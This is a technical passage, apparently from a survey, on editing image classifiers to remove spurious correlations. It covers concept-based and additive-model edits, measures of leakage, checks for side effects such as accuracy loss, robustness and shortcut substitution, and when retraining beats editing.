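In one task, all the cars in the training photographs were in snow. The volunteers' edits to the hybrid model raised accuracy on cars without snow from 64.0% to 80.7% and overall accuracy from 78.4% to 81.6%. This implies that accuracy on the other four classes hardly changed, from 82.0% to about 81.8%, so the edits did more than make the model predict "car" more often.

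The volunteers had an easier job than most designers would, because they knew which class to inspect and a cat obviously has nothing to do with a keyboard. Deciding whether to remove "road" from a car classifier would be harder.

### An accurate rule that needs changing

Some rules are wrong even though they describe the data correctly. Caruana (2017) recounts a study from the mid-1990s that compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients were at high risk and should go to hospital. One method learned explicit rules, including one that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because asthma patients tended to seek help sooner, and because doctors considered them at very high risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care.

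The model learns the risk of death under the treatment that patients actually received:

$$P(\text{death}\mid x)=\sum_t P(\text{death}\mid x,t)\,P(t\mid x),$$

where $x$ describes the patient and $t$ is the treatment. Suppose 95% of patients with asthma receive intensive care and 6% of them die, while 25% of the others die. The overall rate is about 7%, below the 10% or so for pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that sends low-risk patients home would then withdraw the treatment that kept the rate low, and a quarter of its patients with asthma might die. Testing the model on more records from the same hospital wouldn't reveal the danger, because those patients received the same care.

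Neural networks were the most accurate method in the study, but the researchers used logistic regression on patients. They could read the asthma rule in the rule-based model, but couldn't tell what else a neural network had learned. A readable model later showed that the data also made chest pain and heart disease look protective. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract, the old neural network had probably learned these patterns too.

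### Redrawing a curve

With GAM Changer, the tool from *Interpretability, Then What?*, people edit the curves of a generalized additive model. For a risk of death $p$, the curves add up as follows:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_k(x_k),$$

where $f_j$ is the curve for measurement $x_j$. A user can select part of a curve and flatten it, draw a straight line across it, or make it rise steadily. Changing one curve leaves the others as they were.

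The researchers worked with a physician to edit a pneumonia model from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues. They set the effect of asthma to zero, so that having asthma no longer lowers the predicted risk. They call this edit conservative, since the true risk without special care may well be above average. The right value can't be estimated from the records, because few patients with asthma went without that care.

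Another edit concerned patients over 100, whom the model gave about the same risk as people 30 years younger. Physicians worried that this would deprive them of care, so the team raised their predicted risk to that of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool and added two false alarms, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. Because edits that affect so few patients barely change overall accuracy, the tool also shows accuracy among the affected patients and which groups they belong to. The patients affected by this edit were disproportionately women.

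A physician also edited a model that predicts whether children need treatment for sepsis. The data covered 26,564 patients, and the researchers kept a fifth of them for testing. The predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether fever medicine worked. The physician flattened the dip so that the model wouldn't underestimate these children's risk. These edits were based on medical judgement, and the researchers had not yet measured whether they helped patients.

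People who can read a rule may still disagree about it. Seven data scientists tried the tool on a model that predicts loan repayment, in which applicants with very little debt scored worse than those with slightly more. Five of them thought this made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five flattened the score curve anyway, one because they thought applicants shouldn't be penalized for having no debt.

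### Why a zero coefficient isn't proof

The main objection to all these edits is leakage, where a concept's value carries information beyond the concept itself. Suppose the detector for plough blades in the bus example also responds to snow, because it learned from photographs of ploughs clearing snow. In the photograph of the bus, it outputs 0.7 instead of 0.1. After the designer deletes "snow", the score for "snowplow" is $1.0+3.0\times0.7=3.1$, which is higher than the 2.8 for "bus", so the snow still determines the prediction even though its coefficient is zero.

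Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two forms of leakage using mutual information $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If $\hat c_i$ is the model's value for a concept and $c_i$ the true one, leakage occurs when

$$I(\hat c_i;y)>I(c_i;y)\qquad\text{or}\qquad I(\hat c_i;\hat c_j)>I(c_i;c_j).$$

In the first case the value contains too much information about the label $y$, and in the second too much about another concept. Training can encourage both, because predicting labels better lowers the loss. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from local biopsies. The treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. The model may therefore encode that information in the value for "tumour grade", and a doctor who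 corrects the grade would change the recommendation for the wrong reason.

A deleted concept can also survive without this kind of leakage. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to remove spurious concepts from models trained on Waterbirds and MetaShift, a collection of objects in different contexts. The original Waterbirds model used "beach", "sea", "harbor" and "lake" as evidence for waterbirds. After the removal, they retrained the model's last layer on the same data, and the model began to use "water".

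In the hybrid model, spurious information can also reach the prediction through the second layer, which bypasses the concepts. In the experiment with known spurious concepts, deleting and rescaling gained 5.8 points in the hybrid and 9.3 in the plain model. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to information left in that layer. But the volunteers' edits gained almost as much in the hybrid (9.4 points) as in the plain model (9.9), so the extra layer doesn't always reduce the gain much.

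### Remedies

A common remedy for leakage is to round each concept to 0 or 1 and train the output layer separately, on the true concept values. A rounded value can carry little extra information, and training the output layer this way doesn't add any to the concepts. Parisini and colleagues conclude that such models have no leakage by definition. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes weaker leakage even with two-valued concepts, so rounding alone may not be enough.

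Neither step corrects a detector that mistakes snow for a blade. With the weights in the table, rounding 0.7 up to 1 would raise the score for "snowplow" to 4.0. Detectors added after training may be especially prone to such mistakes. *Concept Bottleneck Models* found that concept values read from an ordinary network had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for a network trained to produce them.

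Leakage scores can help compare models, but a low score doesn't mean an edit will work. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs and found almost no leakage in one of them, because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Changing how such a model uses a concept would presumably have little effect on its predictions.

Enouen and Galhotra's remedy, CBDebug, uses the concepts a user removes to guide retraining. It scores every training image for those concepts, then gives more weight to images that break the usual link between concept and label, such as a waterbird on grass, and mixes unwanted backgrounds into the others. The table shows worst-group accuracy for post-hoc models and for PIP-Net, whose concepts are typical image patches.

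| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 25.8 | 84.5 | 71.9 | 52.4 |
| Concepts removed | 13.9 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 55.0 |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 33.2 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 53.3 |
| Removed, then CBDebug | 51.9 | 89.3 | 79.4 | 57.3 |

Removing concepts made the post-hoc models worse, whereas the volunteers in the 2022 study had improved theirs. The volunteers changed the weights of one class, while Enouen and Galhotra removed each concept for all classes. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the post-hoc models, with only 10 to 30 concepts, had relied on the background instead of the useful concepts, so removing the background concepts left little to base predictions on. PIP-Net, which has 100 to 200 concepts, did better after concepts were removed.

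CBDebug had the best worst-group accuracy of these methods in all four settings, but on Waterbirds the post-hoc result varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Reweighting without the mixed-in backgrounds did slightly better there, at 55.6%. Both versions need the original training images and labels, so a user who has only the finished model can't use them.

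## How are edits checked for unintended side effects?

To check an edit for side effects, researchers compare the original and edited classifiers' predictions on images where the edit should change nothing. How much damage they find depends on which images they choose. When Brown and colleagues reviewed the field in 2023, most studies of edited models had measured little more than accuracy on the usual test set. This is the weakest check, because most test images have nothing to do with the edited concept.

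### A quarter of a percentage point

In their tests on restyled photographs, Santurkar and colleagues considered only settings that lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.25 percentage points. If no setting met the limit, they left the network unedited. They report that the exact limit made little difference to their results.

ImageNet's test set has 50,000 photographs, so the limit allows 125 additional mistakes. Before editing, the VGG16 model correctly classifies about 37 of the 50 photographs in an average class, so an edit could make it fail on every photograph in three such classes and stay within the limit.

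Overall accuracy also hides changes that cancel out. Suppose an edit makes the network wrong about $b$ photographs it used to get right, and right about $c$ photographs it used to get wrong. Over $N$ photographs, accuracy changes by

$$\frac{c-b}{N}.$$

An edit with $b=125$ and $c=0$ just passes, but so does one with $b=1{,}000$ and $c=875$, which affects 15 times as many photographs.

A designer can learn more from the same test set by counting the new mistakes in each class. Suppose an edit causes 500 new mistakes. If they fell at random across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, there would be only about a one-in-six chance that at least one class had five or more. Real mistakes cluster more than that because some classes are harder than others, so a high count doesn't prove that the edit damaged a particular concept, but the designer can use it to decide which photographs to look at.

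### Photographs with snow in them

Santurkar and colleagues also checked the snow edit where it was most likely to cause errors, on the 246 ImageNet test photographs in which a segmentation model found snow. Accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or from 227 correct to 224. They conclude that the edit did not affect such images disproportionately.

Three photographs are too few to support or refute that conclusion. If the edit caused three new errors and corrected none, the 95% confidence interval for the share of photographs with new errors runs from about 0.3% to 3.5%. The observed loss of 1.2 points is nearly five times the limit set for overall accuracy. But if the edit were equally likely to cause an error or correct one, three changes would all be in the same direction a quarter of the time. The three photographs could also belong to one class, and three new errors on photographs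 of skis would lower accuracy on "ski" by 6 points.

An edit that causes no new mistakes on 246 photographs could still cause some on others. If an edit causes no new mistakes on $n$ photographs, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of new mistakes is below about $3/n$, which is 1.2% for $n=246$. Lowering this bound to 0.25% would take about 1,200 photographs with no new mistakes.

Test photographs chosen with a segmentation model may miss some side effects. The model finds what people would call snow, but the edit acts on anything whose key resembles the key for snow, which might include white paintwork or sand. The share $s(k)$ from the rank-one formula measures how strongly the edit acts on a key $k$. A designer could rank photographs by the largest absolute share anywhere in the picture and test those at the top. She would still need to include pictures where the edited feature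 is legitimate evidence, such as the ordinary iPod photographs that showed the damage from fine-tuning CLIP.

### Images near the decision boundary

The snowy photographs were also easy for the network. Before the edit, it classified 92% of them correctly, compared with 74% of the whole test set. An edit can change the scores for an easy photograph considerably without changing the prediction.

Let $z_1$ be the score of the predicted class and $z_2$ the score of the runner-up. In a standard classifier, the difference between them is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

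$$z_1-z_2=\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}.$$

Suppose a network gives "collie" 98% and the runner-up 1% on one image, and 42% and 38% on another. The two classes' logits differ by 4.6 on the first image and 0.1 on the second. An edit that lowers both differences by 0.5 changes only the second prediction, although it disturbs the network equally in both cases.

Yang, Huang and colleagues therefore measured locality on images close to the decision boundary, where a small disturbance can change the label. They argue that most of ImageNet's validation images lie too far from the boundary to test locality properly. They used their vision transformer's predicted probabilities to select 2,071 difficult images from ImageNet, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and drawings.

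A changed label on one of these images often matters little, because the network's original prediction was close to a guess. The locality rate on such a set is useful for comparing edits, but an edit will change predictions far less often in ordinary use than it does on this set. The set is also specific to one network, since an image that is ambiguous for one classifier may be easy for another.

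Measuring the change in $z_1-z_2$ avoids both problems because every test image contributes, whether easy or hard. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) uses the average size of this change to find out which features a classifier relies on. He compares the effect of altering a suspected feature with the effect of alterations known to be irrelevant. Someone editing a classifier could use the same control, comparing how much the edit changes $z_1-z_2$ on unrelated images with how much a slight crop or a change of brightness does.

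### Blurry photographs and other shifts

In practice, a classifier is also used on pictures unlike those in its test set. Brown and colleagues studied whether editing makes a network less robust to such pictures by testing their edited networks on corrupted photographs, such as blurred ones or ones with artificial snow. For the restyled photographs, they applied 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths each.

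They define two penalties. Let $f$ be the original network and $f'$ the edited one. Let $D$ be the ordinary test photographs and $E$ the restyled ones that the edit should help with, and let $\tilde D$ and $\tilde E$ be their corrupted versions. Then

$$P_{\text{original}}=\text{Acc}(f',\tilde D)-\text{Acc}(f,\tilde D),\qquad P_{\text{edit}}=\text{Acc}(f',\tilde E)-\text{Acc}(f',E).$$

When the snow edit is tested on blur, $P_{\text{original}}$ compares the accuracy of the original and edited networks on blurry photographs from all ImageNet classes. $P_{\text{edit}}$ compares the edited network's accuracy on blurry and sharp photographs of vehicles in snow. A negative value means a loss of accuracy.

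In one study, every editing method the researchers tried had negative penalties, and they concluded that editing nearly always makes a network less robust. Their evidence is stronger for the original task than for the edited one.

$P_{\text{edit}}$ doesn't take the original network's accuracy into account, so it can't show that editing made the network less robust. Blur makes almost any classifier less accurate. Suppose the original network recognizes 40% of snowy vehicles and 25% of blurry ones, and the edited network recognizes 70% of snowy vehicles and 50% of blurry ones. The penalty is −20 points, even though the edited network is twice as accurate as the original on the blurry photographs. The original network also lost 15 points to blur, so the edit can account for only 5 of the 20. The penalty can still help to compare editing methods.

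$P_{\text{original}}$ has the right baseline but combines two kinds of damage. If an edit costs 2 points on sharp photographs and 2 on blurry ones, the penalty is −2, although the network has become no more sensitive to blur. Subtracting the change on ordinary photographs separates the two:

$$\big[\text{Acc}(f',\tilde D)-\text{Acc}(f,\tilde D)\big]-\big[\text{Acc}(f',D)-\text{Acc}(f,D)\big].$$

A negative result means that the edit caused an extra loss of accuracy on corrupted photographs, which a check of ordinary accuracy would miss. Both versions are useful because a designer cares about the total loss as well as its cause.

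The study's most informative comparison is between the 2021 rank-one method, which Brown and colleagues call rewriting, and a method that trains one layer towards the same target without limiting the rank of the change. Rewriting lost less accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs at every strength of corruption. On the edited task, it also had smaller penalties than two methods that train many layers. This agrees with the earlier evidence that limiting the rank of an edit protects the rest of the network. But the averages include edits that worked to different degrees, and an edit that achieves less may also do less damage. A fairer comparison would match the methods on how well their edits worked.

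The way Brown and colleagues chose their edits may have exaggerated the damage. For each case, they kept the weights that were most accurate on the restyled photographs, apparently without a cap on lost accuracy like the 0.25-point cap used in 2021. Such a cap would probably lead to weaker edits that do less harm.

They also disclose a flaw that works in the other direction. Their exemplars came from the same ImageNet photographs that the robustness test uses in corrupted form, so some of the test pictures had already been used to edit the networks. The overlap averaged 0.2% of the photographs and was at most 1%, too little to make much difference.

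### Making only part of an edit

If an edit does too much damage, a designer can apply a fraction of it. Let $W$ be the original weights and $W'$ the edited ones. Interpolation uses a weighted average of the two,

$$(1-\alpha)W+\alpha W'=W+\alpha\,(W'-W),$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0, the original network, to 1, the full edit. For a rank-one edit, the average is $W+\alpha\Lambda(C^{-1}u)^\top$. The edit still acts along the same direction, but every correction to the layer's output, before any nonlinear step, shrinks to a fraction $\alpha$ of its full size. The designer can try many values of $\alpha$ without training anything again.

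Brown and colleagues tried this on the vehicles in snow, using a VGG16 edited either with a rank-one change or by freely training one layer. Accuracy on ImageNet generally fell as accuracy on the snowy vehicles rose. The curve relating the two was roughly concave, so the first gains on snowy vehicles came with the smallest losses on ImageNet. Suppose the full edit gains 20 points on snowy vehicles and loses 4 on ImageNet. On a concave curve, an interpolated network that keeps 10 of the 20 points loses at most 2 on ImageNet, and possibly much less.

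The method called 1-layer interpolation fine-tunes a single layer on labels and then interpolates. PAINT does the same with the whole network. The two were compared by teaching CLIP three tasks it does poorly: reading handwritten digits (MNIST), reading house numbers (SVHN) and estimating distances in street scenes (KITTI).

On the two digit tasks, training the whole network gave a better trade-off between the new task and ordinary ImageNet accuracy than training a single layer. For estimating distances, training one of the later layers could be better. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, training certain layers preserved more accuracy than training the whole network in all three tasks, though on the digit tasks only when $\alpha$ was close to 1. Training other layers preserved less accuracy than training the whole network.

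A robustness check is worth running separately because the two rankings differ. A designer who compared the digit networks only on ordinary photographs would have preferred whole-network training and might have missed that a single-layer version held up better under corruption.

These CLIP experiments used training sets for the new tasks, so they are closer to ordinary fine-tuning than to an edit from a few exemplars. For the rank-one snow edit, Brown and colleagues plot only ordinary ImageNet accuracy against accuracy on snowy vehicles. It is reasonable to guess that a smaller $\alpha$ also restores that edit's robustness to corruption, but the plots don't show whether it does.

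### When another shortcut takes over

An edit can change how much a classifier relies on other spurious features it has learned, often called shortcuts. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) reports that methods for suppressing one shortcut often increase a classifier's reliance on another.

UrbanCars, the dataset Wang and Lu used, was built to study such side effects. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, the background and the object beside the car each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of pictures, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%.

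Li, Evtimov and colleagues criticize worst-group accuracy for this kind of data, because it mostly reflects the group where both cues mislead. They measure each cue separately. The background gap, for example, is

$$\text{Acc}(\text{unusual background, usual object})-\text{Acc}(\text{training mix}),$$

where the second term averages the groups in the proportions of the training set. The object gap swaps the roles of the two cues, and a third gap uses pictures where both are unusual.

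They also found a shortcut in ImageNet itself, where many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test photograph lowered a ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. A ResNet-50 trained on restyled photographs, which should make it rely less on texture, gained 52 points on cartons from the watermark.

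The 12 points amount to only six photographs in a class of 50, which is weak evidence that one shortcut replaced another. Across all classes, the watermark reduced accuracy less in the network trained to rely less on texture (17.3 points) than in the ordinary one (26.7 points).

Alavi offers a mathematical explanation for the effect. In his simplified model, the classifier adds up the evidence from the core feature and from each shortcut. A shortcut that agrees with the label with probability $\rho$ contributes

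$$s=\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

to the correct class when it agrees and $-s$ when it doesn't. The core feature's contribution has the same form. With $\rho=0.95$ for both the background and the object, each contributes 2.94 either way. Suppose the core feature is 90% reliable, which gives 2.20. The table shows the total evidence for the correct label on pictures where the core feature is intact. A negative total means a mistake.

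| Background and object | Unedited | Object ignored | Both ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both usual | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Unusual background, usual object | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Usual background, unusual object | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Both unusual | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

Ignoring the object makes the classifier fail on cars with an unusual background. Its reliance on the background is unchanged, but the object no longer outweighs the misleading background. Alavi calls this the loss of accidental support. The worst total still improves, from −3.69 to −0.75, and he proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as the classifier learns to ignore more shortcuts. A designer who reports only worst-group accuracy would therefore miss the new failure.

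In simulations of the simplified model, 98.4% of the losses predicted by the theory occurred. The share dropped to 35% when the shortcut was altered in only half of the training inputs, because the classifier still used the shortcut to some extent.

Neither paper tested weight edits. Li, Evtimov and colleagues compared training methods, and Alavi altered images and retrained on them. But an edit that removed the object's contribution and left every other weight alone would produce the same table, so an edit can in principle cause this kind of failure. Wang and Lu's experiment on UrbanCars comes closer to a test because it corrected features inside the network. Correcting one cue increased the average influence of the other by about 5%, a small effect in a single dataset.

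To check for unintended side effects, a designer can change one remaining cue at a time, then several together, and compare how the original and edited networks respond. Counting changed predictions isn't always enough. Alavi shows that two shortcuts can together outweigh the core feature even though altering either one alone never changes a prediction. The average change in $z_1-z_2$ would reveal both shortcuts.

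He also derives an upper limit on the error rate of any trained model when one cue changes, which could apply to an edited classifier. For a single kind of alteration, such as swapping the background, it says that with probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$\text{error}\le \hat e+\varepsilon_1+\frac{\hat\Gamma+\varepsilon_2}{1-\bar\delta},\qquad \varepsilon_i=\sqrt{\frac{\log(3/\eta)}{2n_i}} .$$

Here $\hat e$ is the error rate on $n_1$ ordinary labelled images, and $\hat\Gamma$ is the share of $n_2$ altered images on which the prediction changes. People check a sample of the alterations, and $\bar\delta$ is an upper bound on the share that damaged the subject. With $\hat e=10\%$ on 10,000 images, $\hat\Gamma=4\%$ on 2,000 and $\bar\delta=5\%$, the error rate is at most 19% with 95% confidence.

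The images must not have been used to make the edit, and whether an alteration passes inspection must not depend on what the image shows. The limit also doesn't cover cues that nobody thought to alter, or several cues changing at once, so it can't replace the combined test.

### One edit after another

Most studies of image classifiers test each edit on a fresh copy of the network. Yang, Huang and colleagues used a fresh copy for every image in their benchmark. They left editing with several unrelated images at once to future work. A designer who maintains a classifier will make new edits to a network that has already been edited.

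The damage can then accumulate. If edit $i$ corrects its own key by $\delta_i$ and reaches another key $k$ with share $s_i(k)$, then to a first approximation the layer's output for $k$ has shifted after $n$ edits by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\,s_i(k).$$

If the shifts are about equally large and point in unrelated directions, the size of their sum grows roughly with the square root of the number of edits, so 100 edits do about ten times the damage of one. If the shifts all point the same way, 100 edits do 100 times the damage.

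Later edits can also undo earlier ones, because nothing in a later edit specially protects the key from an earlier one. Adding that key to $C$ would help very little, since it would be one of the millions of keys that make up $C$. A limit on lost accuracy doesn't stop losses from accumulating if the designer compares each version only with the previous one. Twenty edits that each lower accuracy by 0.25 points would all pass, but together they would lower it by 5 points.

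Most of the evidence on repeated edits comes from language models, where Meng and colleagues found that 10,000 successive rank-one edits destroyed nearly all of a model's accuracy on unrelated facts. Far fewer corrections may harm an image classifier. In Liu and colleagues' test with 93 misclassified skin lesions, the sparse-mask method lost 28 points, but another method lost only one, so the damage doesn't depend only on the number of corrections.

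One alternative is to store corrections outside the network and apply them only to inputs that match, as Yang, Huang and colleagues describe in their survey of language-model methods. This leaves the original weights intact, but it works poorly with large numbers of edits and, like reactive correction, depends on recognizing the right inputs.

Anyone with access to the weights could also use these methods to plant a fault deliberately.

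### Which checks to run

The evidence supports a set of checks that is longer than the usual one but needs few new photographs. Someone preparing to release the snow edit could do the following:

1. Set aside test images that played no part in making the exemplars, computing $C$ or choosing the settings.
2. Count new mistakes and new corrections separately, for each class, instead of relying on the change in overall accuracy.
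3. Test several hundred images that contain snow or have keys similar to the key for snow, making sure to include classes such as "ski", and report a confidence interval.
4. Measure how far the scores move on unrelated images, or count changed predictions on images near the network's decision boundary.
5. Run both networks on corrupted copies of the ordinary photographs and of the snowy vehicles.
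6. Change the other cues the classifier is known to use, such as backgrounds and watermarks, one at a time and together.
7. After any later edit, repeat the checks against the original network and confirm that the earlier corrections still work.

If the edit fails, reducing $\alpha$ is the easiest thing to try. The designer is then tuning $\alpha$, so she should choose its value on separate images and use the images she set aside only to test the final version.

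## When does retraining do better than editing?

Retraining tends to do better than editing when the designer has, or can make, enough images that break the spurious correlation, such as waterbirds on land. With only a few such images, the difference is smaller, and some kinds of retraining do worse than editing. The two categories also overlap. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) counts constrained fine-tuning as a form of model editing, and the kind of retraining that takes the least compute changes no more of a network than some edits do.

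### Refitting the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) replace the last layer of a trained classifier with a newly fitted one and leave the earlier layers unchanged. They call this deep feature reweighting. They fit the new layer on a balanced dataset, in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common. To build this dataset, they keep all the images of the rarest combination and draw the same number from each of the others. They repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the weights.

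Retraining the last layer raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%. Group DRO, which requires a background label for every training image, reached 91.4%. On CelebA's hair-colour task, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%. Fitting the layer takes minutes on one graphics card, even with 1.2 million images.

The method works because the network has usually learned the core feature already. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds and tested them on the same birds against a plain grey background. One network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey. Another network, which had never seen a waterbird on land or a landbird on water during training, scored 38.4% on the ordinary images and 94% on grey.

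These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned about birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder subject in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, worst-group accuracy was 0%. With a new last layer, the network could still classify the bottom half well if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. When the digit didn't match the label in 1% of the training images, a new last layer was enough for all three kinds of subject.

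This favors editing, because an edit can't easily supply a feature that the network never learned. If the network already represents the bird, an edit only has to stop the background from outweighing it. Refitting the last layer also tests, with little compute, whether the network represents the bird.

Last-layer retraining can even be a rank-one change. With two classes, the prediction depends only on the difference $w$ between the two rows of weights, so replacing the layer amounts to

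$$W'=W+\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}(w'-w)^\top,$$

apart from the constants. On Waterbirds, rank-one edits by Yang, Akhtar and colleagues gained 6 points of worst-group accuracy from ten clean samples, and last-layer retraining gained 18 from a balanced set. They edited a ResNet-34 and mostly worked on other layers, so the two gains aren't directly comparable. But rank alone can't explain the gap. Ten images may simply be too few to choose a good direction.

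Refitting can also avoid the damage that projection does. In the earlier bird example, projecting out the water direction is the same as changing the last layer's weights from $(2,1)$ to $(0,1)$, which is why the evidence from the body fell from 2.0 to 0.8. Refitting could instead give weights of $(0,2.5)$, which ignore the water and keep the evidence at 2.0. With enough balanced images, refitting should therefore do at least as well as projection at the same layer. With only a few, it can overfit, because it involves estimating every weight, while projection requires only one direction.

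### Features the last layer can't separate

Retraining the last layer can change a feature's weight but can't split the feature in two. This limit matters for the skin-lesion classifier that Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) studied in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, where some features responded to the lesion when it was alone in the picture but switched to a coloured patch when there was one.

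Nearly half the benign lesions in Le and colleagues' data had patches and no malignant ones did, so they pasted patches into some malignant images. Last-layer retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without patches from 64.4% to 85.8%. They report 85.8% as the worst-group accuracy because that group was the worst before retraining. But accuracy on benign lesions without patches fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, which made them the new worst group, so worst-group accuracy rose by 13 points rather than 21.

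The retrained classifier was also more accurate on lesions with a patch than on those without one: 98.6% against 85.8% for malignant lesions and 95.8% against 77.7% for benign ones. A classifier that ignored patches wouldn't show this difference. All the patches beside malignant lesions were pasted and all those beside benign lesions were real, so the new layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. Anyone who tests an edit by pasting patches beside malignant lesions should paste some beside benign ones too.

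Sometimes the core feature is present in an earlier layer but missing from the last. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) fit the new classifier to selected features from every layer and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. An edit can also target an earlier layer.

Other habits involve the whole network. ImageNet classifiers tend to go by texture when texture and shape conflict, and an ordinary ResNet-50 followed the shape in only 21.4% of such images. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting the last layer on restyled photographs, while a network trained from scratch on the same photographs reached 81.4%. When the training data also included ordinary photographs, refitting reached 30.6% and training from scratch 34.7%. Full retraining therefore had a large advantage only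 when the training data left out ordinary photographs, and the resulting network's ImageNet accuracy was 60.3%, compared with 76.0% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

### Making the missing images

Last-layer retraining fails when no image breaks the correlation, because the designer then can't build a balanced dataset. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) create the missing images from existing ones in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. For Waterbirds, one person spent just over four hours marking which squares of a 16 × 16 grid contained the bird in 287 images. A small network learned from these to find the bird in the rest. The method then cuts out each bird, fills the hole in the background, pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds and trains a classifier on the results.

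Roder and Schweighofer's method reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.0% with the full training set, compared with 90.7% for last-layer retraining. They then removed all 240 training images that broke the correlation. Their method still reached 92.2%, while last-layer retraining fell to 15.1%, below the 33.4% from ordinary training.

The claim that the method works without any images that break the correlation needs qualifying, because Roder and Schweighofer tuned its settings partly on worst-group accuracy, using the version of the data that included the rare groups. Waterbirds also favors the method, because its creators made the test images the same way, by pasting birds onto backgrounds. A better test used computer-generated pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks, with each type's usual surroundings changed between training and testing. Worst-group accuracy was 87.2% with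 background swapping, 9.5% with ordinary training and 9.2% with last-layer retraining.

Swapping can only use backgrounds that are in the training set. If every photograph shows a dry road, it can't produce a snowy one. It also can't remove a spurious feature that belongs to the object itself. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from toxicity tests on rats. The classifier has to tell two stages of ovarian follicle apart by their layers of cells, but it uses size instead, because follicles at the later stage are usually larger.

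Counterfactual knowledge distillation uses a generative model to change each training image just enough to flip the classifier's prediction. A teacher, who can be a human expert, then judges whether the true class has changed. For example, if the generative model has only enlarged an early follicle, the teacher still labels it as early, and the method adds the altered image to the training set with that label. After going through the images, the method retrains the classifier and repeats the process, so nobody has to identify size as a spurious feature beforehand.

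On the follicles, average accuracy over the four combinations of stage and size rose from 65.9% to 83.9%. The method also works when the correlation is perfect, but it depends heavily on the generator. On images of tumour tissue, three older generators left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, while the one Bender and colleagues chose raised it from 55.3% to 78.7%.

### Describing the class in words

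A designer may find it easier to describe what a class looks like than to say what the classifier does wrong. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4o, a vision-language model, to apply such descriptions to individual images. They pick the training images on which the classifier is most confident, since easy shortcuts tend to produce confident predictions. For each image, they compute a heat map, divide it into a few regions, and use GPT-4o to identify which regions are irrelevant to the class, based on the description.

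They then fine-tune the classifier with a penalty for being sensitive to those regions. For one image with label $y$, the loss is essentially

$$-\log \hat y_y+\lambda\sum_i\Big(A_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_k\log\hat y_k\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat y_k$ is the probability of class $k$, and $A_i$ is 1 if pixel $x_i$ lies in an irrelevant region and 0 if it doesn't.

In a test on knee X-rays, half the healthy knees in the training set had a hospital tag, but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones did. Editing the rules raised worst-group accuracy by about 16 points on average over seven runs, without lowering overall accuracy. With GPT-5 in place of GPT-4o, the gain was 20 points. Training on a balanced subset of the images raised worst-group accuracy even more but lowered overall accuracy a lot, and last-layer retraining didn't help. If half of the 1,000 training images showed arthritis, only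 about a dozen of those had a tag, so a balanced subset would be very small.

This approach, like background swapping, needs the spurious feature to occupy its own part of the picture. It would struggle with follicle size.

### What each approach requires

| Approach | Must someone know the wrong rule? | Images | Labels for the spurious feature | Access to the old network | Computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
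| Rank-one edit | Yes | One or more exemplars, many unlabelled images for $C$, labelled ones for tuning | A mask on each exemplar | Weights of the edited layer | About a minute once $C$ is known |
| Projection | Yes | Some with and some without the feature, from at least one class | Yes | Internal representations | Little |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes | Every combination of class and feature | Yes, for the balanced set | Representations before the last layer | Minutes |
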